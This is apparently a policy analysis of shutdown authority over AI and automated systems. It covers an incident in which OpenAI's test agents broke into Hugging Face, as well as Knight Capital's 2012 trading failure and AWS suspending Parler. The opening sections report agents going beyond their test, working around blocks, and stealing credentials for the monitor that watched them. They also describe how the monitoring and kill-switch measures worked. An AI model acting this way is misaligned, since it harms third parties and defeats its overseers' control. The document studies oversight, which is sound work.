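Detection took about 85% of the total time, even if carrying out the shutdown lasted until midnight on 20 July. An instant off switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because the agents' last action there came almost six days before the alert.

Even then, the alert concerned only the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI stopped the runs before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

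The companies might have linked the breach to OpenAI sooner. They were in contact on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data. Hugging Face also found the network name of OpenAI's software service during its investigation, though neither company has said when. If Hugging Face had found the name by 17 July and mentioned it, OpenAI could have begun looking two days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps in time to prevent the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

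The agents also did harm in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops. At 14:43, while staff were still investigating, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The timings are different if measured from June. Agents gained administrator rights over the software service on the evening of 26 June, and the monitoring tool raised its alert the next day, so detection took at most a little over a day. The on-call staff correctly worked out that ExploitGym agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised against stopping the run. The decision took 22 days, from 27 June to 19 July, with one interruption.

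On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found and paused some evaluations. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The first new run in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

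Ending the June run alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched in July. But suspending all such tests until somebody understood the message board might well have prevented it. A suspension might also have changed the research model, because OpenAI trained it during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better monitoring would help with missed warnings but not with the decision of 27 June, when staff had the alert and a fairly accurate explanation of it.

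### Cloud providers and government agencies

No cloud provider or government agency is known to have stopped any part of the attack.

The cloud company Modal came closest to being able to stop the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a publicly accessible application that one of Modal's customers was running. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform. If it had known what was happening, it could presumably have suspended the application. That would have made the attack less convenient but might not have ended it, because the agents already had another route to the internet through OpenAI's software service, according to METR. JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, worked with OpenAI on fixing the flaws, but such fixes prevent later attacks and don't end one in progress.

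Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time the company disclosed it publicly. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company told the FBI, which declined to comment. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

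The breach prompted a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, but a legal power to order a shutdown would not have helped on 11 July. An agency would have needed to know which company to send the order to, and even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and paused training again in September. It also changed how it monitors tests and who may stop them.

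OpenAI is extending a system that reads models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts page security and research staff, who can end the experiment, at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or test.

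OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans in their reasoning, but METR did not assess it. OpenAI also made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

The 30-minute rule would have helped on 19 July. A pause half an hour after the 12:03 alert would have stopped the tests more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. That alert was genuine, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the staff had found an explanation that seemed harmless to them, so they might have considered the alert resolved.

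OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. In a reply to members of Congress, it said it aims for fully autonomous shutdown procedures in severe cases. The first measure would not have ended the evaluation on 27 June, because the staff responded and chose to continue. A fully autonomous shutdown could have ended it despite their decision if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

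An automatic stop would interrupt legitimate research whenever there was a false alarm, although a pause that staff can lift disrupts less than a termination. The stop also depends on monitoring that the agents cannot reach. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the monitoring credentials they obtained on 19 July, but the theft shows why the shutdown system needs to be separate from the systems it watches.

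### Whether the developer should keep the switch

OpenAI could stop its own tests more precisely than a cloud provider could have. It could end ExploitGym and lock away one family of models while ChatGPT kept running, and it reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. A cloud provider that suspended OpenAI's account could have shut down a lot of unrelated work. A government would have had to send its order to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, the same day it recognised the problem.

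However, OpenAI has a record of noticing problems late, and in June it saw an alert but carried on. Its staff considered how much stopping would disrupt their own research, while the risk of continuing fell partly on companies that did not know the tests existed. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen the alert, so outsiders could not object.

OpenAI's agents also accessed a Medicare portal in Australia on 18 June, which suggests that the problem was wider than one test. OpenAI learned of the access in August, 44 to 74 days later, a far longer delay than in the Hugging Face case. It reported the access to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it. Hugging Face found its intruder by itself, but an organisation that does not spot such an intrusion depends on the developer to notice and report it.

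These delays are a good reason to let someone outside the company see serious alerts and object when staff decide to continue. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board already oversees the company's safety and security practices, but OpenAI does not describe it as having a role in decisions about individual alerts. A developer could also staff a contact point where victims can report a suspicious network name and have it checked against current tests, which might have taken an afternoon on 17 July. The delays are a poor reason to give a cloud provider or a government the power to shut the system down, since neither would have known when to use it.

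## Knight Capital in 2012: a firm that could not stop its own software

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program. Knight owned the program, ran it on its own servers and needed nobody's permission to switch it off, so its position was like that of an AI deployer, such as the insurer with its 200 claims agents. The program contained no AI model, but it made an average of about 1,500 trades a second without human approval.

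The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the morning's events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The server that Knight missed

The program, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading centres. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to launch a scheme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part.

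The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The same flag had previously activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. After that change, Power Peg would keep trading indefinitely if activated.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so it still had Power Peg. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Given a customer's order to buy 500 shares, a server with the new code would buy 500 and stop, but the eighth server would go on buying.

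| 1 August 2012 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 am | Knight's systems start emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, after 97 of these emails; the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders |
| Within minutes | The NYSE contacts Knight |
| 9:58 am | Trading volume on the NYSE peaks at about six times its recent average |
| About 10:15 am | The unwanted orders have stopped and volume is close to normal |

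The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

### Why stopping took 45 minutes

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account also held trades from other sources. The monitoring tool showed the positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high.

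Knight left the problem to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router was still trading. At one point the team undid the latest change, a sensible first guess when new software fails, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made things worse because the flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Some Knight employees noticed the strange orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to their managers, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. Traders at other firms told the reporters that a single command normally halts trading. Knight could have disconnected its servers, but it had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that technology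 staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for every minute of delay.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits.

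### What the exchange could do

The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange noticed the problem and called Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. The exchange could see that the orders were strange, but only Knight could find out why and stop them at their source. The orders continued for more than half an hour after the warning.

Circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far, halted some of the stocks. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said they had helped to limit the impact, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). But a circuit breaker stops everyone from trading one stock, while the faulty program can keep trading the others. It also reacts only to price, and Knight's program could build up a huge position in a heavily traded stock without moving its price much.

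The exchange could also cancel trades afterwards. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that it found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. In those six stocks, the exchange cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, according to a notice quoted by NPR (2012). Knight therefore had to keep nearly everything it had bought and sold, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

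The narrow cancellation rule was hard on Knight but fair to the people on the other side of its trades, who could not have known the orders were a mistake. Schapiro said clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty.

In September 2012 four exchange operators, including the NYSE's owner, said they were prepared to introduce their own kill switches, according to Markets Media. In February 2014 Nasdaq was still planning a kill switch to cut off members that broke pre-set limits, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). So the exchanges probably had no automatic way to cut off a single broker on the morning of Knight's error. Even if the NYSE had cut Knight off by hand, Knight's router could have kept sending orders to other trading centres.

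### One holder or two

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond its pre-set credit or capital limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

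A broker may still use somebody else's software. But in its *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, faults brokers who do not understand how the software works or who let an exchange alone set the limits.

It makes sense to hold the broker alone responsible, because it knows its customers and its own capital and can tell a pension fund's ordinary $50 million order from a typing error. It can also stop one program and leave the others running. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected to exchange kill switches because they might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one part was at fault. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* called this an odd objection from a firm whose own software had no effective kill switch, and noted that an exchange's switch might have saved Knight a lot of money.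 Joyce was right that an exchange's switch is less precise, but most brokers would accept losing a morning's business to avoid a $460 million loss.

A firm with sole control of a system may still fail to build adequate safeguards. The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the 2012 failure. In 2011 Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

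The EU requires a switch at both trading firms and trading venues such as exchanges. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* covers the firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* covers the venues. Both supplement MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

| | Trading firm | Trading venue |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it must be able to cancel | Any or all of its own unexecuted orders, at every venue | A member's unexecuted orders at that venue |
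| When it may cancel them | In an emergency, on its own decision | When a member cannot delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension |
| How it can prevent new orders | Switch off the program | Suspend the member, on its own initiative or at the request of the member or the regulator, among others |

The firm must know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times be able to use the kill function themselves or reach somebody who can. Senior management must name a person to authorise each new trading program, and the firm stays fully responsible for software it buys. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm with several trading systems does not need one button for all of them, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order,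 or any subset, immediately.

The EU's term "kill functionality" covers only the power to cancel unexecuted orders. That alone would have done little for Knight, whose program was completing well over a thousand trades a second. The powers to switch off the router and suspend Knight's access would have been more useful. A venue must also generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, so an exchange under these rules would have had both the warning and the means to act on it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) reports that ESMA has proposed to recast the venue rules, with more on circuit breakers. The 2017 text was still in force in September 2026.

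A trading venue's kill switch is useful because it still works when a firm's staff are confused or its systems are broken. But a firm may neglect its own controls if it expects the venue to step in. To address this, the EU requires venues to have a policy on their members' duty to operate their own kill function. The switches that American exchanges later introduced are also compatible with the market access rule, as long as brokers remain responsible for their own limits.

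### Who can stop an AI agent inside a company

Adobe's head of AI and data governance writes in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that in most companies nobody has real authority to shut down a harmful AI model. Ethics officers and AI councils can raise concerns, but the decision usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe has given every AI system a named owner and set up a central steering committee that reports to its trust and security organisation, so that the people who can refuse do not work for the product teams.

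The article includes no survey or figures, so "most companies" is one experienced insider's impression. Perez found that authority was often missing, which gives the claim some support, but he counted everyone who might have stopped a system and did not count deployers separately.

An independent committee would help if the people running a system were reluctant to stop it, as OpenAI's staff were after the June alert. Knight's staff had no reason to be reluctant, since every minute was costing their own firm money. They needed an instruction written beforehand to disconnect the router first and look for the cause afterwards. The insurer could write a similar instruction, for example that the engineer on duty must halt the claims agents whenever payments run 20% above normal for an hour, without waiting for the head of claims. Errors in only 12 of 600 claims an hour might not raise payments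 that much, so the supervisor would also need the right to order a halt.

A firm that buys AI from a supplier may have the authority to switch it off but not the ability. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that banks generally obtain their AI from other companies, so the ability to act on a problem often lies outside the bank. This is a serious weakness if the bank has bought a finished service it cannot disable, but much less of one if, like the insurer, it runs its own agents on a bought model. The EU's AI Act puts some duties on deployers, but the trading rules are unusually specific in requiring a firm to know who can use its kill function and how to reach them.

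### Where the comparison with trading fails

An exchange is a natural place for a second switch because every order sent there passes through its systems. An AI agent, however, may send emails, edit customer records and make payments in the same task. No single organisation handles all three, so the emails will still go out even if the bank refuses the payments.

Faulty orders are also easier to recognise than the insurer's wrong payments. Each order has a price, a quantity and a sender, which software can check against fixed limits within seconds. The wrong payments are for ordinary amounts and go to real policyholders, so recognising one means reading the claim and the policy, which is the work the insurer gave to the agents.

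Knight also bore most of the cost of its mistake, although some other investors got worse prices that morning. A deployer whose agents wrongly reject claims may save money while its customers lose it, which would give it less reason to stop the agents quickly. It also can't count on an equivalent of the NYSE's rule for cancelling trades, because nobody can cancel a disclosure of private data.

Knight's router did nothing to keep itself running, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around Hugging Face's attempts to block them. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A kill function like the EU's also works only if the firm knows which programs it is running and where, and OpenAI struggled to work this out in July.

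## Amazon's removal of Parler in 2021

On the night of 10 January 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended the account of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, taking it offline. Parler came back online 35 days later, on another company's machines. A cloud provider can switch off everything a customer runs in its data centres without the customer's help, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could only phone Knight Capital about its faulty orders. AWS has the same power over a customer that runs AI agents.

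### From the first warnings to the return

*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) sets out both companies' accounts. Parler had rented its computing from AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million user accounts by January 2021. Its stated policy was to remove as few posts and members as possible. AWS said it had received reports that Parler was failing to moderate posts that encouraged violence, and that it had repeatedly raised the problem with Parler in the preceding weeks.

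Parler said AWS knew about its work on moderation and had seemed keen to expand their contract. It also said AWS first told it of a material breach only hours before cutting it off. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports as fact that AWS had warned Parler earlier. At that stage, however, this was Amazon's claim, and neither side had yet been required to hand over its internal documents.

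On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Two days later, Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and Parler reported that installations of its app rose by 355%. Parler admitted having a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Google removes Parler's app from its store |
| 9 January | AWS announces the suspension; Apple removes the app |
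| Night of 10–11 January | AWS suspends the account and Parler goes offline |
| 11 January | Parler sues AWS |
| 14 January | The court hears both sides by video |
| 21 January | Judge Barbara Rothstein refuses to order AWS to restore service |
| 15 February | Parler returns on another host |
| 2 March | Parler drops the federal suit and sues in a state court |

In an email on 9 January, AWS said that Parler did "not have an effective process to comply with the AWS terms of service" and that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 pm Pacific time the next day. The press was reporting the email by early that Saturday evening, so Parler had about 30 hours' notice. AWS believed it could have suspended the account immediately, so the delay was a concession. That may be enough time to copy some data, but it is very little time to rebuild a large social network elsewhere.

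On 21 January Parler was still relying on a Russian-owned service for a "bare-bones web presence" (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Parler had been saying publicly that it expected to be back by the end of the month, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. It returned about two weeks later than that.

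### The dispute over 30 days' notice

Parler's main contract argument was that Amazon had not given it 30 days to fix any material breach. Under the clause Parler cited, either side could terminate the agreement if the other committed a material breach and did not fix it within 30 days of receiving notice.

AWS relied on the next clause, which let it terminate immediately, without giving the customer a chance to fix the problem, whenever it had the right to suspend. Another section let it suspend immediately on notice if it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules, so Rothstein found that Parler was unlikely to win on the contract. AWS insisted that it had only suspended the account, while Parler treated the cutoff as a termination. Rothstein did not need to decide which it was because the contract allowed both in the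 same circumstances.

On this reading, the 30-day clause gave customers almost no protection. The wording let AWS suspend a customer for a breach and terminate whenever it could suspend, so it never had to wait 30 days.

Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter to suppress a competitor, arguing that AWS had left Twitter alone although Twitter's users posted similar material. An AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler. The executive also swore that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, although it had signed a contract in December to do so. AWS therefore could not have suspended that service. Rothstein called Parler's evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". She also found little support for Parler's third claim, that AWS had improperly interfered with its business.

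To get an injunction, Parler also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured it. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein accepted that such harm could be irreparable but did not decide whether it was, and noted that Parler had admitted damages could make up for much of it. She gave more weight to the risk of violence if AWS had to restore the service before Parler had a working moderation system.

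The ruling was preliminary, and Rothstein stressed that she was not dismissing Parler's claims. Public Citizen predicted that an appeal would become moot once Parler was back online, and noted that Parler's arguments were shifting to reputational damage. Parler said AWS's rejection had made it toxic to other hosting companies. In March it withdrew the federal case and filed a new suit in a Washington state court that included a defamation claim. The federal case ended without a final decision on whether AWS had broken the contract.

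Rothstein ruled ten days after Parler sued, which is quick for a court, but Parler was offline the whole time. A customer with a stronger case might also have been offline while it waited for a ruling.

### What Amazon's terms allow now

AWS's customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, still allows AWS to suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds applies. These include a material breach, a security risk to anyone, possible fraud, unpaid bills and use that could expose AWS or others to legal liability. An AI agent that attacked another company's computers would clearly give AWS grounds for suspension, but the insurer's faulty claims agents probably would not.

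It is now harder for AWS to terminate a customer's contract immediately than it was with Parler. If the reason for termination is also a ground for suspension, AWS can terminate immediately only if the customer cannot fix the problem or has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

Under these terms, Parler could have argued that it was entitled to 30 days to improve its moderation before losing the account. AWS might have replied that the problem could not be fixed, since it had written in its email that Parler "cannot comply". Even if Parler had won, it would have spent the 30 days offline.

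A customer that AWS wrongly suspends may also recover little in damages. The current agreement excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of the service, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Parler's admission about damages counted against its request for an injunction. Under the current agreement, a court could refuse a customer an injunction because damages are available, and the contract could then exclude most of those damages.

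### What goes down with the account

Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs in it, including harmless services, but doesn't stop anything the customer runs elsewhere. It could also make the cleanup harder for the insurer. To find the wrong payments, the insurer needs the logs that show which claims its agents approved under the faulty rules. If it keeps those logs in the suspended account, it may be unable to read them when the bank asks which payments to hold. A tool that sends cancellations to the bank would also stop if it ran in the same account. The suspension might interrupt some agents halfway through a task. One could have told a policyholder that her claim was approved but not yet sent the payment instruction, and the insurer wouldn't know which policyholders to call.

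The agreement's clause on the effects of suspension covers only fees and service credits, so it does not guarantee access to logs. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves a customer's data in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if they have paid their bills. AWS does not promise this when it terminates for cause. The insurer can protect itself by copying its logs to another company's storage every few minutes and running the cancellation tool there.

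The agreement lets AWS block "any portion or all" of its services, or a single end user, so it could refuse only the insurer's model requests and leave the website and logs running. But the insurer's orchestration software would then switch to the second supplier and keep approving bad claims.

AWS had fewer partial measures available with Parler. It controlled the machines but not Parler's moderation, and it objected to how Parler ran the whole service. It could have given Parler more time, but the posts would have stayed up in the meantime.

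### What a cloud provider can see

AWS could rely on reports from outsiders and give the court examples of the posts. An AI agent's instructions and output, however, are usually private. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

Technical protections can also limit what a cloud provider can see. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data. With Amazon and Microsoft, customers can keep the keys to themselves. All three also sell confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware processes data without letting the cloud provider's staff read it.

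According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud providers hold customers' names, payment details and the internet addresses from which they connect. They know which machines a customer rents and for how long, and they measure power use and network traffic. Some also record how hard each AI chip is working. Providers do not normally inspect the customer's code or data.

These records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer has used:

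**operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × average share of that speed in use × time**

The paper calculates that training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Few customers rent that many chips, so a provider can easily tell which customers to ask about.

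Working out what the chips are doing is harder. In one study the paper cites, software trained on more than 3,000 recorded workloads distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and his co-authors warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud's, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. At that rate, there would be about 500 mistakes in 10,000 workloads.

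Even a perfect classifier would have missed the insurer's error, because approving a wrong claim takes about as much computing as approving a right one. The provider would see normal power use and a normal bill, and would learn of the problem only if somebody reported it.

### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. The proposal covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that rent computing power on a very large scale. It gives providers four roles.

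| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it was in 2024, according to the paper | Use against the insurer's faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect data centres, networks and model weights | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against state-backed ones | None, since nobody has broken in |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their computing use | Highly feasible, and common already | Shows whose agents they are |
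| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much computing it uses | Likely feasible for large workloads, but not for details of code or data | Misses the wrong payments |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off computing power | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one model without seeing code or data | Stops them, along with the website |

The last row is the most relevant to stopping a service. A provider can close an account today, but it cannot reliably find and disable every copy of a particular model on rented machines that its customers control. A regulator that ordered a cloud provider to remove one dangerous model would need the customers' cooperation, or would have to accept that the provider might close whole accounts. This limit does not apply to models that the provider runs itself, such as those in Bedrock.

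Record keeping might help a victim find out who is attacking it. In the Hugging Face attack, records from the cloud company Modal could have identified the customer whose application OpenAI's agents were using, but not OpenAI itself, so Hugging Face would still have needed to trace the connection back one more step.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. A developer could split a large training run among several providers so that none sees the whole, or move to a country with looser rules. The paper therefore considers international agreement essential. Some providers also have a financial interest in the developers they would be checking. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. The paper says such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" and suggests outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

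Amazon reportedly told US officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, but reporting a problem with a partner's product once is very different from routinely policing that product.

### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu argues that a law requiring cloud providers to monitor their customers could violate two parts of the US Constitution. One is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that examines customers' data for its own reasons, but a company can become an agent of the government if the law requires it to search.

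Courts have made this distinction in cases about images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court found that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files for such images, because the law required it only to report images it knew about. By analogy, Lu thinks a cloud provider could report training runs it already knows are suspicious. A law that made the provider search customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

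Lu's argument also depends on the type of data. Courts generally give little protection to business records such as the numbers a person dials, so a government could probably collect bills and measurements of computing use. Lu expects stronger protection for encrypted content, because people encrypt data deliberately to keep it private. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a constitutional right to privacy, since it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. In response, Lu cites later Supreme Court decisions that gave mobile-phone data more protection than older rules suggested. Her position is plausible, but no court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

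The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. Lu thinks the government could still require them to report plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. They would have a stronger objection to judging whether a customer's model could help criminals, since that is a matter of opinion. They might also object to writing software that defeats their own encryption. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it. Others answer that code that only performs a function is not speech.

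These objections are less damaging to the four-role proposal than they first appear, because Heim and his co-authors also consider it unacceptable to give providers direct access to customers' code and data. They prefer usage measurements and, eventually, confidential computing that lets a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. Lu recommends much the same, but points out that the scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Usage data can show that somebody is training a very large model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

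Lu's arguments also apply more to monitoring than to shutdowns, because a cloud provider can close an account without reading anything in it. A regulator that learned of a harmful AI service from its victims could ask the provider to stop it without any search. AWS says it came to act against Parler in a similar way.

### A private company's power over speech

Neither the First nor the Fourth Amendment would have helped Parler. As Rothstein noted, First Amendment rights apply against the government, and AWS is a private company. AWS took a network of 15 million accounts offline before any judge had considered the matter, though most of the users had presumably broken no rule.

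AWS argued that it should not have to host violent material against its will, and that Parler had agreed to its rules. Judge Rothstein accepted both points at that stage. Parler took five weeks to find a new host, but its return shows that AWS could not shut it down permanently. A company that depends on tens of thousands of AI chips would have far fewer alternative hosts.

The defence is weaker when a cloud provider has a commercial reason to remove a customer, but Parler could not show that AWS had one. AWS's lawyers also suggested that Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many lawsuits over content, could defeat an antitrust claim even if a company had removed content to harm competition. Public Citizen called such arguments "disturbing", and Judge Rothstein did not address them. The arguments matter more for AI, because the largest cloud providers sell models that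 compete with their customers' products.

Requiring cloud providers to enforce government rules would change the legal position. If a federal agency had ordered AWS to drop Parler because of its users' opinions, Parler could have brought a First Amendment claim against the agency. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes formal rules on when a developer may lose access, with a process for appealing and for correcting the problem. These would protect a customer more than Parler's contract did, if the appeal came before the shutdown or very soon after it. In an emergency, the appeal would have to come afterward.

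### The US rule on identifying cloud customers

The US government began to build part of this system but had not finished it by autumn 2025. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for these providers to also report foreigners who train large AI models. Commerce published a proposed rule to carry out both orders in January 2024.

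According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes like those of banks. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could prohibit or restrict access by particular foreigners, or by people in particular countries.

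The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected in April 2024 that the definition of the services covered had no "coherent and rational scope" and that providers could not tell what a satisfactory identification programme would involve. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports criticism that checking every foreign customer would raise privacy problems and make American clouds less competitive while doing little against hackers. The paper recommends checking only the few customers that use enough computing to train frontier models.

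Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing one of the two foundations of the Department of Commerce rule. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and Lu still called it a draft that autumn. Cloud providers have no duty to identify customers under the rule unless Commerce makes it final.

Even a final rule along these lines would not have applied to Parler or OpenAI's agents, because it would cover only foreign customers. Heim and his co-authors also want identity checks on domestic frontier developers, and say the government would need new legal authority before it could make cloud providers halt those developers' work.

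## App stores, payment processors and domain registrars

Amazon could take Parler offline because the network ran on Amazon's machines. Apple and Google removed Parler's app during the same three days, but they didn't host the network and could only prevent people from installing the app. Similarly, an AI service needs payment processors to collect money and domain registrars to reach its customers, but these companies don't run its model.

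### The app, the money and the name

An app store lets people find an app, install it and receive updates. If the store removes the app, new users cannot install it, but copies already on people's phones normally keep working as long as the operator's servers respond to them. Most AI services also have a website, which people can use without an app store.

A payment processor takes a customer's card details, requests the money through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and passes it to the business. A business that loses its processor can no longer charge cards, but its servers keep running until it fails to pay for them, which may take months.

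A domain registrar registers a name, such as example.com, for its owner. When someone types the name, their browser looks up the server's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS) and contacts it. The address comes from name servers, which a separate DNS provider may run. If the registrar or the DNS provider drops a customer, browsers can't find the server by that name, but it is still running at the same address and the operator can point another name at it.

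A government can get a similar result by ordering internet providers to block a service. If the providers refuse to look up its domain name, users can still reach it by switching to another DNS service. If the providers discard traffic to its address, users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through another country.

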